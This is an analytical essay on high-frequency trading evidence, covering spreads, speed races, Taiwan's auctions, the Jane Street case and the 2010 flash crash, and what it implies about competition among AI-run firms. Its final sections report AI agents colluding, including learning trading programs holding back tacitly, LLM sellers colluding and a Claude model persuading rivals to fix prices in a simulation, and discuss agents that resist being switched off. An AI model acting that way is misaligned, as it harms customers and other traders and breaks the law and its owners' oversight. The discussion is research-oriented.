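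## Whether the winners' profits track benefits to others

A trading firm can grow without making anyone else better off. Suppose two firms each earn $100. The first sells 10,000 shares for a cent less than the next-best offer and still makes a cent on each, so its customers save $100. The second buys at stale quotes five microseconds before its nearest rival can. Without this firm, the rival would have bought at the same quotes five microseconds later, and no investor would have noticed the difference. Both firms have the same profit to reinvest, so competition favours them equally.

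Real firms do some of both, and their accounts do not separate the two, so researchers have looked at what happens to other traders when HFT firms enter a market. A Canadian study and a Swedish one reached opposite conclusions.

### Narrower spreads on a new Canadian exchange

The Canadian exchange Alpha opened in November 2008, and for its first five months no HFT firm traded there. Brogaard and Garriott followed the 11 HFT firms that arrived over the next few years. Because the firms entered stock by stock, making 1,121 first entries in 279 stocks, the economists could match each newly entered stock with a similar one on Alpha that no HFT firm had entered around that date. They compared the month before the entry with each of the three months after it.

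The main measure was the effective spread, calculated only for trades that non-HFT traders started. This spread is twice the gap between the price a trader got and the midpoint of the best bid and offer. The table shows, in basis points, what happened when a firm that mostly posted offers entered a stock.

| Firm entering the stock | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second HFT firm | −38.4 | −42.2 | −34.5 |
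| Third HFT firm | −4.5 | −4.0 (could be chance) | −4.5 (could be chance) |
| Fourth or later | −0.8 (could be chance) | −1.0 (could be chance) | −1.4 (could be chance) |

Someone who accepts a posted offer pays half the spread, so a 38-basis-point fall in the spread saves them about $19 on a $10,000 trade. Firms that mostly took liquidity had little measurable effect, and there was no clear sign that they did harm.

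The savings came partly from market makers' earnings. The part of the spread that they still held five seconds after a trade fell by 27 basis points when the second firm arrived. The HFT firm already in the stock lost about 5 percentage points of trading volume, while the combined HFT share rose by 5, so the newcomer must have captured about 10. In an earlier draft written with Anna Pomeranets, Brogaard and Garriott used a different sample and found that established firms' revenue also fell, though that result could be due to chance.

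In this case, the firms' profits went together with a public benefit. According to the economists, wide spreads and weak competition attracted the firms to Alpha, and their arrival narrowed the spreads.

In the earlier model of the race for stale quotes, the number of fast firms does not affect the spread. Brogaard and Garriott think a different model fits better, in which each firm chooses how much to trade, knowing that a larger quantity will lower the price it can charge. With *N* identical firms, the total supplied is *N*/(*N* + 1) of what perfect competition would produce. That is a half with one firm, two thirds with two and three quarters with three, so each new firm adds less to the total than the one before.

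The second firm helped more than the third, as predicted, but by a larger margin. In the formula, the second firm adds a sixth and the third a twelfth, so the second should help twice as much. On Alpha it helped more than eight times as much, perhaps because second firms tended to arrive in stocks that still had very wide spreads. From the fourth firm on, additional firms hardly changed the spread, which does not contradict the race model.

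### Worse trading conditions in Stockholm

Breckenfelder (2019) found the opposite in *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*. He studied the 30 stocks in Stockholm's main index from June 2009 to January 2010, when international HFT firms were just starting to trade there. His data included the firms' names, and nearly all trading in these stocks took place on one exchange.

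Breckenfelder found 228 changes in which a stock went from one active HFT firm to two or more, or the reverse. He compared trading conditions for up to three days before and after each one, using stocks with a single HFT firm as the control group.

| Measure | With competing HFT firms |
|---|---|
| Spread | 5% wider (about 1 basis point) |
| Price movement per krona traded | 18% larger |
| Price movement per krona of net buying | 23% larger |
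| Other traders' volume in orders that the book could not fill completely | 36%, up from 32% |
| Volatility over five-minute periods | 9% higher |
| Volatility from one day to the next | no clear change |

When one of two HFT firms left, conditions improved by about as much as they had worsened when a second firm arrived. This makes it less likely that the same news caused both the entries and the deterioration.

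Breckenfelder thinks this happened because competition changed how the firms traded. He classified a purchase as speculative if the price had risen over the previous five minutes and then fell back over the next five, and treated sales the same way. Speculative trading rose from 29% of HFT volume to 41% when firms competed. Competing firms were also on the same side of the market in about 70% of five-minute periods, so they often pushed the price in the same direction.

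This resembles the race model, in which nobody can snipe a fast firm's quotes until a second fast firm enters. But a price swing over ten minutes is very different from a race that ends in microseconds. The evidence suggests that competition moved firms away from market making, but it doesn't show that they were sniping one another.

A change in the rules allowed a further test. On October 26, 2009, European exchanges reduced the tick size, the smallest amount by which a quoted price can change, for many stocks. Breckenfelder divided the 30 stocks into three groups:

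- Stocks whose tick size stayed the same saw no change in HFT activity.
- Stocks with a moderately smaller tick saw the HFT share of trading double, from 8% to 16%, with no increase in competition between HFT firms.
- Stocks with the smallest ticks relative to their price attracted additional HFT firms, and the HFT share tripled to about 24%.

Comparing these groups let him separate the effects of more HFT trading from those of more competition. More HFT trading left conditions unchanged or improved them, and reduced the price movement caused by net buying by about 17%. More competition increased that movement by 21% and five-minute volatility by 15%. He concluded that regulators might encourage high-frequency trading but should discourage competition among HFT speculators. The two tests agree, but 30 stocks is a small sample for such a broad conclusion.

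### Why the two studies may disagree

Spreads were much wider on Alpha than in Stockholm. Even after the third HFT firm had entered Alpha, the average spread there was around 175 basis points, compared with 100 for the same stocks in Toronto. In Stockholm, average spreads ranged from 9 to 24 basis points. After a second firm arrived on Alpha, the spread fell by more than the entire average spread of any of the Swedish stocks. With so few market makers, Alpha had much more to gain from another one.

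Alpha was also only one of several exchanges where the same shares traded. Breckenfelder objects that it handled 7% to 18% of trading in Canadian stocks, so a firm that was new to Alpha might have been competing in Toronto for years. Such a firm could narrow Alpha's spread by quoting Toronto's prices there. Investors using Alpha would benefit, but competition in the stock as a whole might not have changed.

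Breckenfelder also points out that Alpha was growing and installing faster servers, which might have narrowed spreads anyway. The Canadian design partly addresses this, because the comparison stocks traded on the same servers. Not all market-wide data support his view. He acknowledges that Boehmer and colleagues' Canadian study, which covered every exchange in the country, linked closer similarity between HFT strategies to lower short-term volatility, but replies that similar strategies may just reflect more HFT.

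The studies also counted different entrants. Brogaard and Garriott included a firm only if it kept trading the stock for three months, which excludes firms that disrupted the market and left sooner. Breckenfelder's main test covered a few days around each change, when a new firm may still have been adjusting its programs. But his test of the tick-size reform covered about three months, and competition looked harmful in that test too.

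The results are compatible if the first few HFT market makers help a market that lacks them, while more rivalry in a busy market does modest harm. Neither study tested this directly, and both describe markets from more than a decade ago.

### What other traders pay

Changes in the spread can matter more to investors than the firms' profits. Baron and colleagues estimated that HFT firms cost other traders in Sweden between 0.11 and 0.43 basis points of the value traded, or 11 to 43 öre on a trade of 10,000 kronor. The London estimate of race profits, 0.42 basis points of all trading, is near the top of that range.

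The extra basis point of spread that Breckenfelder found would cost an investor half a basis point on each trade at a posted price, slightly more than the highest Swedish estimate. The savings on Alpha were dozens of times larger. An HFT firm can therefore help or harm other traders by much more than it earns, and neither effect would appear in its accounts.

### Why exchanges keep selling speed

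An exchange's rules help determine whether a firm can profit from being a few microseconds faster. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020) explains why competition among exchanges may not lead them to offer the rules that investors prefer.

At the time, all 13 US stock exchanges processed orders one at a time as they arrived. They earned little from trading fees. A share bought on one exchange can be sold on any other, and brokers can easily compare prices, so a small increase in fees would drive orders away. The average fee at the three largest exchange groups was about $0.0001 a share for each side of a trade. On roughly a trillion shares a year, this brought in around $200 million.

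Speed is different, because only firms with a fast connection to an exchange can reach stale quotes there. A firm that wants to win races everywhere must buy colocation and data from every exchange, so no exchange gains much by undercutting the others. These sales brought in about $1 billion in 2018, five times as much as trading fees.

The exchanges can take only part of the profit from the races, because trading firms choose where to post their quotes and can avoid an exchange that charges too much. The economists calculate that all the exchanges together could take at most about 30%.

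In the model, an exchange that ended the speed race would attract all the trading, because its market makers would no longer lose money to snipers and could offer better prices. It could charge a fee as long as the fee was smaller than the saving. But other exchanges could copy the new rules, and competition would push the fee to zero. The exchanges would also have lost their income from selling speed.

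Suppose, with invented numbers, that two exchanges each earn $100 million a year from speed. If one switches, it earns $150 million for a year, until the other copies it. After that, neither earns anything from speed or from having switched. The first exchange gains $50 million once and loses $100 million in every later year. It would do better not to switch, even if investors would save far more than the exchanges would lose.

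An exchange with little to lose should be more willing to try. The only American proposal of this kind for an ordinary, publicly displayed market came from the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had about 0.5% of trading. The exchange withdrew the plan after being bought by the New York Stock Exchange's parent group. This fits the theory, though one case cannot confirm it.

Budish and colleagues suggest that a subsidy or cheaper licensing for one new exchange could be enough, and that regulators might not need to impose new rules on every exchange, because the newcomer would win business from the rest. That depends on investors' orders moving quickly to the better market, a prediction nobody has properly tested.

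### Which traits different rules reward

A batch auction matches all the orders from a set period at a single price. A five-microsecond lead matters only if the auction's deadline happens to fall within those five microseconds. With an auction every tenth of a second, the chance of this is

0.000005 / 0.1 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. Firms that reach the same auction have to compete by offering better prices.

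A speed bump is a deliberate delay between an order's arrival and its processing. If it delays all orders equally, their sequence stays the same and so does the value of being first. If it delays only orders that take liquidity, the market maker gets extra time to cancel its quotes.

| Rule | What a lead of a few microseconds is worth |
|---|---|
| Orders processed one at a time | Often the whole prize |
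| Same delay for everyone | The same as before |
| Delay only for orders that take liquidity | Little against the market maker, but still useful against other snipers |
| Batch auction | Almost nothing |

### Taiwan's switch from batch auctions

The largest real test was a change in the opposite direction by the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held an auction about every five seconds until March 23, 2020, when it began processing orders continuously. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones, using the three months ending in January 2020 and the three months starting in May.

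The part of the spread that covers market makers' losses from trading just before the price moves against them rose by 36.4%, as the race model predicts when snipers can reach stale quotes. The rest, which covers market makers' other costs and their profits, fell by 10.9%, but the effective spread still rose by 5.1%. In less actively traded stocks the two changes cancelled out, and prices did not become clearly more accurate. Trading volume rose, which gives exchanges a reason to prefer continuous trading even if it costs investors more.

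Citadel Securities studied the same switch and drew the opposite conclusion. Its *Market Lens* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer near the best price more than doubled, volatility fell by 18% and volume rose by 15%, after allowing for changes in Hong Kong. It estimates that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year.

Some of these figures are weaker than they look. Citadel Securities got 15% by subtracting Hong Kong's 80% rise in volume from Taiwan's 95% rise, but Taiwan's volume grew only about 8% relative to Hong Kong's (1.95 / 1.80). The lower estimate of savings uses volatility over two minutes as a proxy for the spread, although volatility can fall for many other reasons. Citadel Securities also earns money from continuous markets. The increase in shares on offer is harder to dismiss, and large investors would value it. Indriawan and colleagues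 found slightly fewer shares available at the best price, but did not measure the next few price levels.

The pandemic began at almost the same time as the switch, so neither comparison fully separates their effects. The Korean one is more convincing because it matches individual stocks and leaves out the most turbulent months.

Neither study is a good test of the auctions that reformers have in mind. Budish and colleagues think a millisecond or less would be long enough to end the race, and Taiwan's auctions were at least 5,000 times as long. Waiting five seconds exposes a trader to real risks that waiting a millisecond does not. Auctions can be too slow. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that trading conditions improved overall when Taiwan shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014.

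### Speed bumps in a laboratory and in Toronto

Real firms' spending on speed is hard to observe, so *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) reports an experiment with 56 students at the University of Toronto. They played in groups of three over 32 rounds. In each round they received some money, chose how much to spend on a faster connection, and then raced one another for a prize. A computer acting as market maker tried to cancel the prize before anyone reached it.

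Without a speed bump, the students spent 75% of their money on speed. A delay for everyone did not change their spending. A delay that exempted the market maker reduced it by 20%, and longer delays reduced it further. Most of the spending continued because the students still had to beat each other. A race among three students with delays of several seconds only roughly imitates a stock market, but the result matches the reasoning in the table above.

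Alpha, the exchange in the Canadian study of entry, introduced a speed bump in September 2015, a random delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that took liquidity. The winning margin in the London races was typically 5 to 10 microseconds, so even a fairly slow market maker on Alpha would have had time to cancel an outdated quote before another firm traded against it.

Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that after the exchange Alpha introduced a speed bump, fast market makers there earned more, at the expense of other market makers and of trading conditions in the market as a whole. An investor with a large order often has to buy on several exchanges. Fast market makers could see the purchases on other exchanges and withdraw their offers on Alpha while the speed bump was still delaying the investor's order. The speed bump reduced the value of fast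 sniping but increased the value of reacting quickly to trades on other exchanges.

Anderson and colleagues also studied this change and found no effect on spreads in the wider market, as Khapko and Zoican report. Investors who often used Alpha filled more of their orders. Alpha also changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so it is hard to tell how much the speed bump contributed to either result. The exchange later replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond, according to TSX (2023).

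### India's case against Jane Street

Rules also determine which profits are legal, and that boundary is in dispute in the Indian case against Jane Street. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused four companies in the Jane Street group of manipulating share indexes. In its order, summarized in Kansal (2025), SEBI identified suspicious trading on 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025, all of them days when options expired.

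An option on a share index pays out according to the index's level. The main index in this case was Bank Nifty, which tracks Indian bank shares. SEBI alleged that Jane Street bought bank shares and futures heavily enough to push the index up, while taking much larger option positions that would gain when it fell. The firm then sold the shares and the index dropped.

A hypothetical example shows why this could be profitable. Suppose a firm buys $500 million of shares and raises the index by 1%. It then takes option positions that gain as much from a fall as a $3.5 billion bet against the index. When it sells the shares and the index returns to its starting point, it loses about $5 million on the shares and gains about $35 million on the options. A strategy like this requires a lot of capital, but the firm doesn't need to be a few microseconds faster than its competitors.

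SEBI ordered the group to deposit 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million), which it described as unlawful gains, and barred the companies from Indian markets. Jane Street had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025). Its profit on index options was 432.9 billion rupees, or about $5.1 billion at the same exchange rate, according to The Week's *Sebi bans Jane Street entities for alleged expiry-day index manipulation* (2025). The firm therefore probably lost money on its other Indian trading. The disputed gains were about a ninth of the option profits.

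The alleged scheme would produce losses on shares and larger gains on options, but so could legitimate arbitrage. If options imply a higher index level than the shares do, a firm can buy the shares, use options to bet against the index, and wait for the prices to meet. Jane Street has described its trading this way. The two positions are about the same size in ordinary arbitrage, so SEBI stressed how much larger the option positions were.

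The order was provisional, and SEBI issued it without first hearing from the firm, according to Legal 500. Moneylife's *Jane Street Accused of Massively Rigging India’s Derivatives Market* (2025) reports that Jane Street disputed the findings at once. Jane Street deposited the money later that month, and SEBI lifted the trading ban. The firm also appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears challenges to SEBI's decisions.

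Jane Street argued at the tribunal in September 2026 that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). It denied the accusation again in early October (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The two sides also disputed access to trading data and other documents. On October 7 the tribunal asked SEBI to specify which documents it had given Jane Street beyond those it was legally required to share, and the hearing was due to continue the next day (Business Standard, *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty*, 2026).

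In September 2026, SEBI acted against two related Indian companies over similar allegations. It said they had used futures trades to distort the prices of smaller stocks and profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

Jane Street's revenue from the disputed trades would be the same whether SEBI or the firm is right about them. On SEBI's account, the profits came from traders who bought and sold options at prices that Jane Street had distorted, while on the firm's account, its trades brought the prices of shares and options closer together, which helps other traders.

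### The crash of May 6, 2010

HFT firms may provide a useful service on most days and withdraw it when other traders need it most. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. That September, the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator published a joint report on the crash.

They traced the start of the sharpest fall to a mutual fund company selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. HFT firms bought some of the contracts at first, then began selling to keep their positions small. They also traded heavily with one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

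In one 14-second period, HFT firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Judged by volume alone, the market was very active, but hardly anyone was willing to hold what the fund was selling. The futures exchange's computer then halted trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

The trouble had already spread to individual stocks. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and some HFT firms stopped trading. With so few offers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels moments earlier, some at a cent a share. The exchanges and regulators later cancelled these trades.

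*The Flash Crash*, a 2017 article by Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, examined the futures trading account by account. It found that the 16 HFT accounts did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the preceding days. They routinely bought or sold the last few contracts at a price just before it changed, and limited how much they held. These habits were profitable on ordinary days, but on May 6 they added to the pressure on prices.

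The mutual fund's selling may not have been the only trigger. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much he contributed to the fall remains disputed.

An HFT firm that stops quoting during a crash gives up a few minutes of income and may avoid a ruinous loss. It usually has no duty to stay, so leaving can be sensible for each firm even when it is disastrous for the market. The SEC first responded in June 2010 by approving five-minute trading pauses for large stocks whose prices had moved by 10% within five minutes. The pauses gave buyers time to come back but did not change the firms' incentive to leave.

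## What the case shows about firms run by AI agents

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI agents, not people, make most of the decisions, including those on strategy. Some researchers expect competition to produce many such firms and to favour the ones that people control least. HFT firms have competed through software for more than two decades, so they are a natural place to look for evidence. An argument from these firms to AI-run firms has four premises:

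1. HFT firms are automated in the way that matters.
2. Selection shaped them.
3. We know which traits selection favoured.
4. AI-run firms would compete under similar conditions.

HFT firms have automated their orders, but people still make most decisions about strategy and capital. Selection probably shaped the firms, since slow ones earned less and many newcomers left the market, but nobody seems to have separated its effect from that of firms changing their own methods. Speed relative to other firms is the only trait with good evidence that selection favoured it, and that evidence is more than ten years old.

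So even if AI-run firms competed under identical conditions, the trading record would support only the modest prediction that competition rewards whatever puts an automated firm slightly ahead when a slight lead decides who gets paid. How far this applies outside trading depends on the fourth premise.

### Claims that competition removes human control

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will meet three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He predicts that developers will build many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that work best. He expects companies to check the agents' work carefully at first, then stop after months or years without a mistake, because checking costs money. He also expects companies that refuse to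 let agents make decisions to lose business to companies that allow it.

Selection would then act on the agents' own traits. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better. He calls such traits selfish because they help an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. By that standard, some selfish behaviour appeared in trading firms when machine learning replaced strategies that people had written and could explain.

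*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming selfish agents. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people's work. Labour has received about 60% of US economic output for more than a century. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose both their income and their influence over what companies produce. This could happen without any company wanting it. AI systems would make faster and better decisions about investment and supplies and would be cheap to copy, so a company that kept strict human oversight could become uncompetitive.

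*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents its argument through several versions of one story. Managers buy software that recommends decisions, then let it manage their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and manufacturing, trade with one another until they need nothing from companies outside the group. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

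Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another. Critch thinks the order makes little difference to the outcome, because competitive pressure keeps eliminating slower ways of producing things. He concludes that making each AI system safe would not be enough, and that society would also have to reduce that pressure.

None of the three works relies on evidence from trading firms. Hendrycks mentions securities trading once, as something companies already use AI for. Kulveit and colleagues list trading among the choices that people have partly delegated to algorithms, and suggest that financial markets might become too fast for people to take part in. The omission is most surprising from Critch, who used to work as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street.

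The history of trading supports part of what they say. Software took over most market making within about ten years, and a firm that approved each order by hand could not have kept up. But competition did not remove people from decisions about risk. Virtu grew while requiring a person to restart any frozen strategy, and Knight nearly went bankrupt after its software failed to enforce a limit.

This is weaker evidence against the claims than it may appear. The law required some of these controls, so we can't tell how many firms would have kept them voluntarily. People may also have kept managing these firms only because, until recently, no software could.

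Market makers often prefer trading with slower customers, and they pay for small investors' orders partly to avoid trading with other fast firms. This fits badly with the part of the story where Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is quicker. Automated firms that earn their money from slower customers have a reason to keep those customers, though not necessarily to treat them well.

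### What critics reply

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give the most detailed reply to Hendrycks. They agree that AI development could meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and is less so when intelligent planners direct it from above. In a talk described in Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. He thinks developers can select for helpfulness in the same way, even in a highly competitive race.

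In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in computers as well as in living things. But he disagrees with Hendrycks about who does the selecting. Hendrycks had already argued that people under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so human choice and natural selection lead to much the same result.

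Trading programs look more like domesticated animals than wild ones. Managers choose which programs to run, and the programs do not copy themselves or seek money of their own. Boudry and Friederich may therefore be right that domestication prevents selfish software. But software that does what its owner wants can still harm other people. Managers selected trading programs for profit, and programs that worked as their owners wanted still traded against outdated quotes before they could be updated, and stopped trading during the crash of May 2010.

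*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether it would be bad to hand decisions to AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that shared our goals might decide better. It also asks why society could not deal with problems as they appear. Trading gives mixed evidence on this. The 2010 crash was sudden and obvious, and US regulators approved automatic trading pauses about a month later. But the race for speed, which imposes a small continuing cost, has gone on for many years even though economists have proposed a remedy, partly because exchanges make money from the race.

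*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' assume uninterrupted technological progress. In trading, software for placing orders became thousands of times faster than any person, while automation of strategy and management advanced much less. Extrapolating smoothly from reaction times in 2010 would have given a poor forecast of who runs these firms today.

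### Five differences between trading and other industries

Hendrycks expects selection among AIs to be strong if they adapt quickly, there are many different kinds, and competition is intense. Trading meets these conditions unusually well, but AI-run firms in other industries might not.

| Condition in high-frequency trading | Selection in most other industries |
|---|---|
| A single goal, measured in money | Weaker for real quality, stronger for whatever firms measure |
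| Results within seconds | Weaker |
| Contests partly over a fixed sum | Usually weaker, but stronger where one firm can serve everyone |
| Owners who take the profits and can stop the software | About the same, but stronger if owners lose either power |
| Strict licensing | Stronger |

A trading firm can measure how much each of its programs contributes to profit. A hospital group would find this much harder to do for an AI agent that schedules its nurses, because the agent might save money this year but cause experienced staff to leave over the next three years. The group would probably judge the agent by something easier to count, such as unfilled shifts. Selection would then favour agents that fill shifts, whether or not patients are better off. Hendrycks similarly notes that an AI can spread by only appearing useful.

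The speed of results affects how well selection can distinguish skill from luck. Suppose that half of one company's construction projects succeed and 60% of a better company's do. To see the difference at two standard deviations, an observer needs about

4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 196

projects from each. At 20 projects a year, this takes almost ten years. Now suppose that 50% of one trading firm's trades make money and 50.5% of another's do. The observer needs about 80,000 trades from each firm, but a firm trading as often as Virtu did in 2014 makes that many in a fortieth of a day. Selection can therefore act on a much smaller advantage in trading, provided that the trades are reasonably independent.

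AI-run firms could learn sooner whether their decisions work by testing them in simulations or on small groups of customers. That would help an online shop more than a builder or a drug company, whose results depend on slow physical processes.

A race for a stale quote has a fixed prize, so whatever one firm wins, the others don't. In a growing industry, a less efficient firm can expand even as it loses market share. A trading firm that needed a person to approve each order would lose every speed race. But suppose human oversight only reduces a company's growth from 10% a year to 9%, and the company starts level with a single rival that grows at 10%. It would still have 48% of their combined business after ten years and 39% after fifty. The company would lose share because of its oversight, but slowly enough that governments and customers would have time to respond.

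A trading strategy also stops being profitable once too much money follows it. A software company is less limited in this way and can serve millions more customers at little extra cost. In such an industry, selection may remove mediocre firms more slowly but allow the best one to grow much larger.

Human owners slow selection by taking money out. If a firm earns 20% a year on its capital and pays half of that to its owners, it grows by 10% a year and is 2.6 times as large after ten years. If it keeps all its earnings, it is 6.2 times as large. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. A firm that owned itself would have no outside owners to pay, so it would outgrow an equally profitable rival that paid its owners.

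Owners can also remove harmful traits by stopping software they dislike, if they notice the problem in time. Knight's staff could disconnect the faulty router but took 45 minutes to stop it. Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents that are inconvenient to switch off, for example because a company has built its daily work around them. Trading doesn't test this prediction, because a program that only places orders cannot persuade anyone to keep it running.

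Licensing makes trading a poor model for industries with looser rules. A trading firm that dropped its automatic risk checks to save a microsecond would break the law. Where no such rule exists, a company that drops costly controls can gain an immediate advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be common, because governments regulate and tax human labour heavily but have few equivalent rules for AI. Banking, medicine and aviation are regulated more like trading. Licensing also makes it more expensive to start a firm, so there are fewer new firms for selection to act on.

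The fourth premise is therefore true of a few industries at most. Online advertising is probably the closest match, since programs bid within a fraction of a second for a limited number of ad spaces and soon learn whether anyone clicked. Construction and drug development are very different. An AI-run firm in those industries could still drop human control, but it would more likely do so because managers expected to save money than because selection had already eliminated the firms that kept it.

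### Learning programs that trade against one another

All of this assumes that AI-run firms would compete. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs might stop competing without anyone telling them to. They built a model of a market in which a few speculators know something about an asset's value. They then replaced the speculators with programs that learn by reinforcement, which means trying different actions and repeating those that earned the most.

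The programs learned to trade less on their information than competing traders would. This raised their profits, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. Prices became less informative and other investors found it harder to trade, according to Aldridge's summary of the work.

The earlier formula for traders who exploit the same price pattern shows why holding back is profitable. The figures below are for two traders, in units where one trader alone would make 250 a round.

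| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 111 | 111 |
| Both hold back | 125 | 125 |
| Only B holds back | 141 | 94 |

If both are holding back, A can gain 16 by trading more for one round. But if B responds by competing for the next two rounds, A makes 111 in each instead of 125, losing 28 in total. A therefore does better by holding back, as long as B would notice and respond. Two programs can learn this by trial and error without exchanging messages.

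Dou and colleagues found such threats when there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset's value. When random trading is low, an unusual price is a fairly reliable sign that a rival has traded more.

Under other conditions, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program trades heavily and loses money through bad luck, it lowers its estimate of that strategy and may never try it again or learn that it works well on average. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and profit from one another's caution. Aldridge reports that this is nicknamed "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even in markets where prices are efficient.

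Selection would probably affect the two mechanisms differently. Threats protect cooperation because a newcomer that trades heavily soon meets retaliation. If cooperation comes only from a shared learning flaw, a newcomer that learned better could trade heavily, take profits from the others and grow. Easy entry might therefore eliminate the flaw but not the threats. The experiment did not include newcomers, so this is a conjecture.

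Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means making a secret agreement, and the economists themselves say there was no agreement or intent. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, also notes that the programs did not need the kind of explicit coordination that breaks antitrust rules. Brown's objection is reasonable and matters for the law, but the effect on other investors is the same whatever the behavior is called.

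The experiment also doesn't show that real trading firms behave this way. The race for stale quotes explains the steady combined revenue of the Swedish HFT firms as well as successful restraint does.

Older experiments found similar behaviour outside finance. Aldridge cites work from 2020 by Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing programs learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish any program that undercut the rest. In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues ran simulated auctions in which sellers run by language models were more likely to collude when they could message each other. Some models colluded more readily than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behaviour.

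Aldridge draws a further lesson by comparing these programs with the random traders of Gode and Sunder's 1993 experiment. A market can work well with foolish traders if they make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake at once. Their similarity could also weaken selection, which depends on differences between firms. If a thousand AI-run firms rented the same model and gave it similar instructions, only their luck, capital and customers would affect which ones succeeded. Hendrycks expects plenty of variety because users will adapt agents to their own needs, but such changes may not alter the agents' underlying tendencies.

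### AI agents that run businesses

Experiments in which an AI agent runs a whole business are newer and much smaller. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Newer models with better tools did better later that year. The shop had little competition, so the experiment tested whether an agent could run a business but not how competition would affect it.

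A contest called Alpha Arena came closer to the trading case. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about 17 days. One model gained about 22%, another gained about 5%, and the other four lost 30% or more. This might look like rapid selection for skill, but two and a half weeks is very short. Allowing for luck in both results, two models' annual Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) would have to differ by about

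2√2 / √(17/365) ≈ 13

for the gap to reach two standard deviations. An investor who gave more money to the winner would mostly have been rewarding luck and a willingness to take risks.

Andon Labs has also run simulations in which several agents operate competing vending machines for a year. In a run it described in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, persuaded its rivals to fix prices. This resembles Hendrycks's example of an agent with weak constraints, but selection did not produce the behaviour. The agent tried price fixing because it had a goal, few restrictions and enough general knowledge to recognize that cartels are profitable. Competition would spread the behaviour later if owners saw such agents earning more and copied their instructions.

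Research on AI shoppers suggests another way for a business to win customers without offering anything better. Aldridge describes a 2025 study in which Allouah and colleagues had AI agents choose among products. The agents showed systematic biases, which depended heavily on the model. A seller that discovered such a bias could gain customers by changing only its product descriptions. If most buyers used the same few models, one discovery could work on nearly all of those buyers, much as one fast program can trade against stale quotes in hundreds of stocks.

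None of these contests let successful agents reinvest over many rounds while unsuccessful ones closed and new ones entered. In an experiment that did, researchers could record how closely each agent followed its instructions and the law at the start, then see which agents controlled most of the money at the end. They could also vary one condition at a time, for example by delaying results or requiring human approval for large decisions. This would test the fourth premise more directly than waiting for AI-run firms to appear, and simulated firms can go through hundreds of generations within a year.
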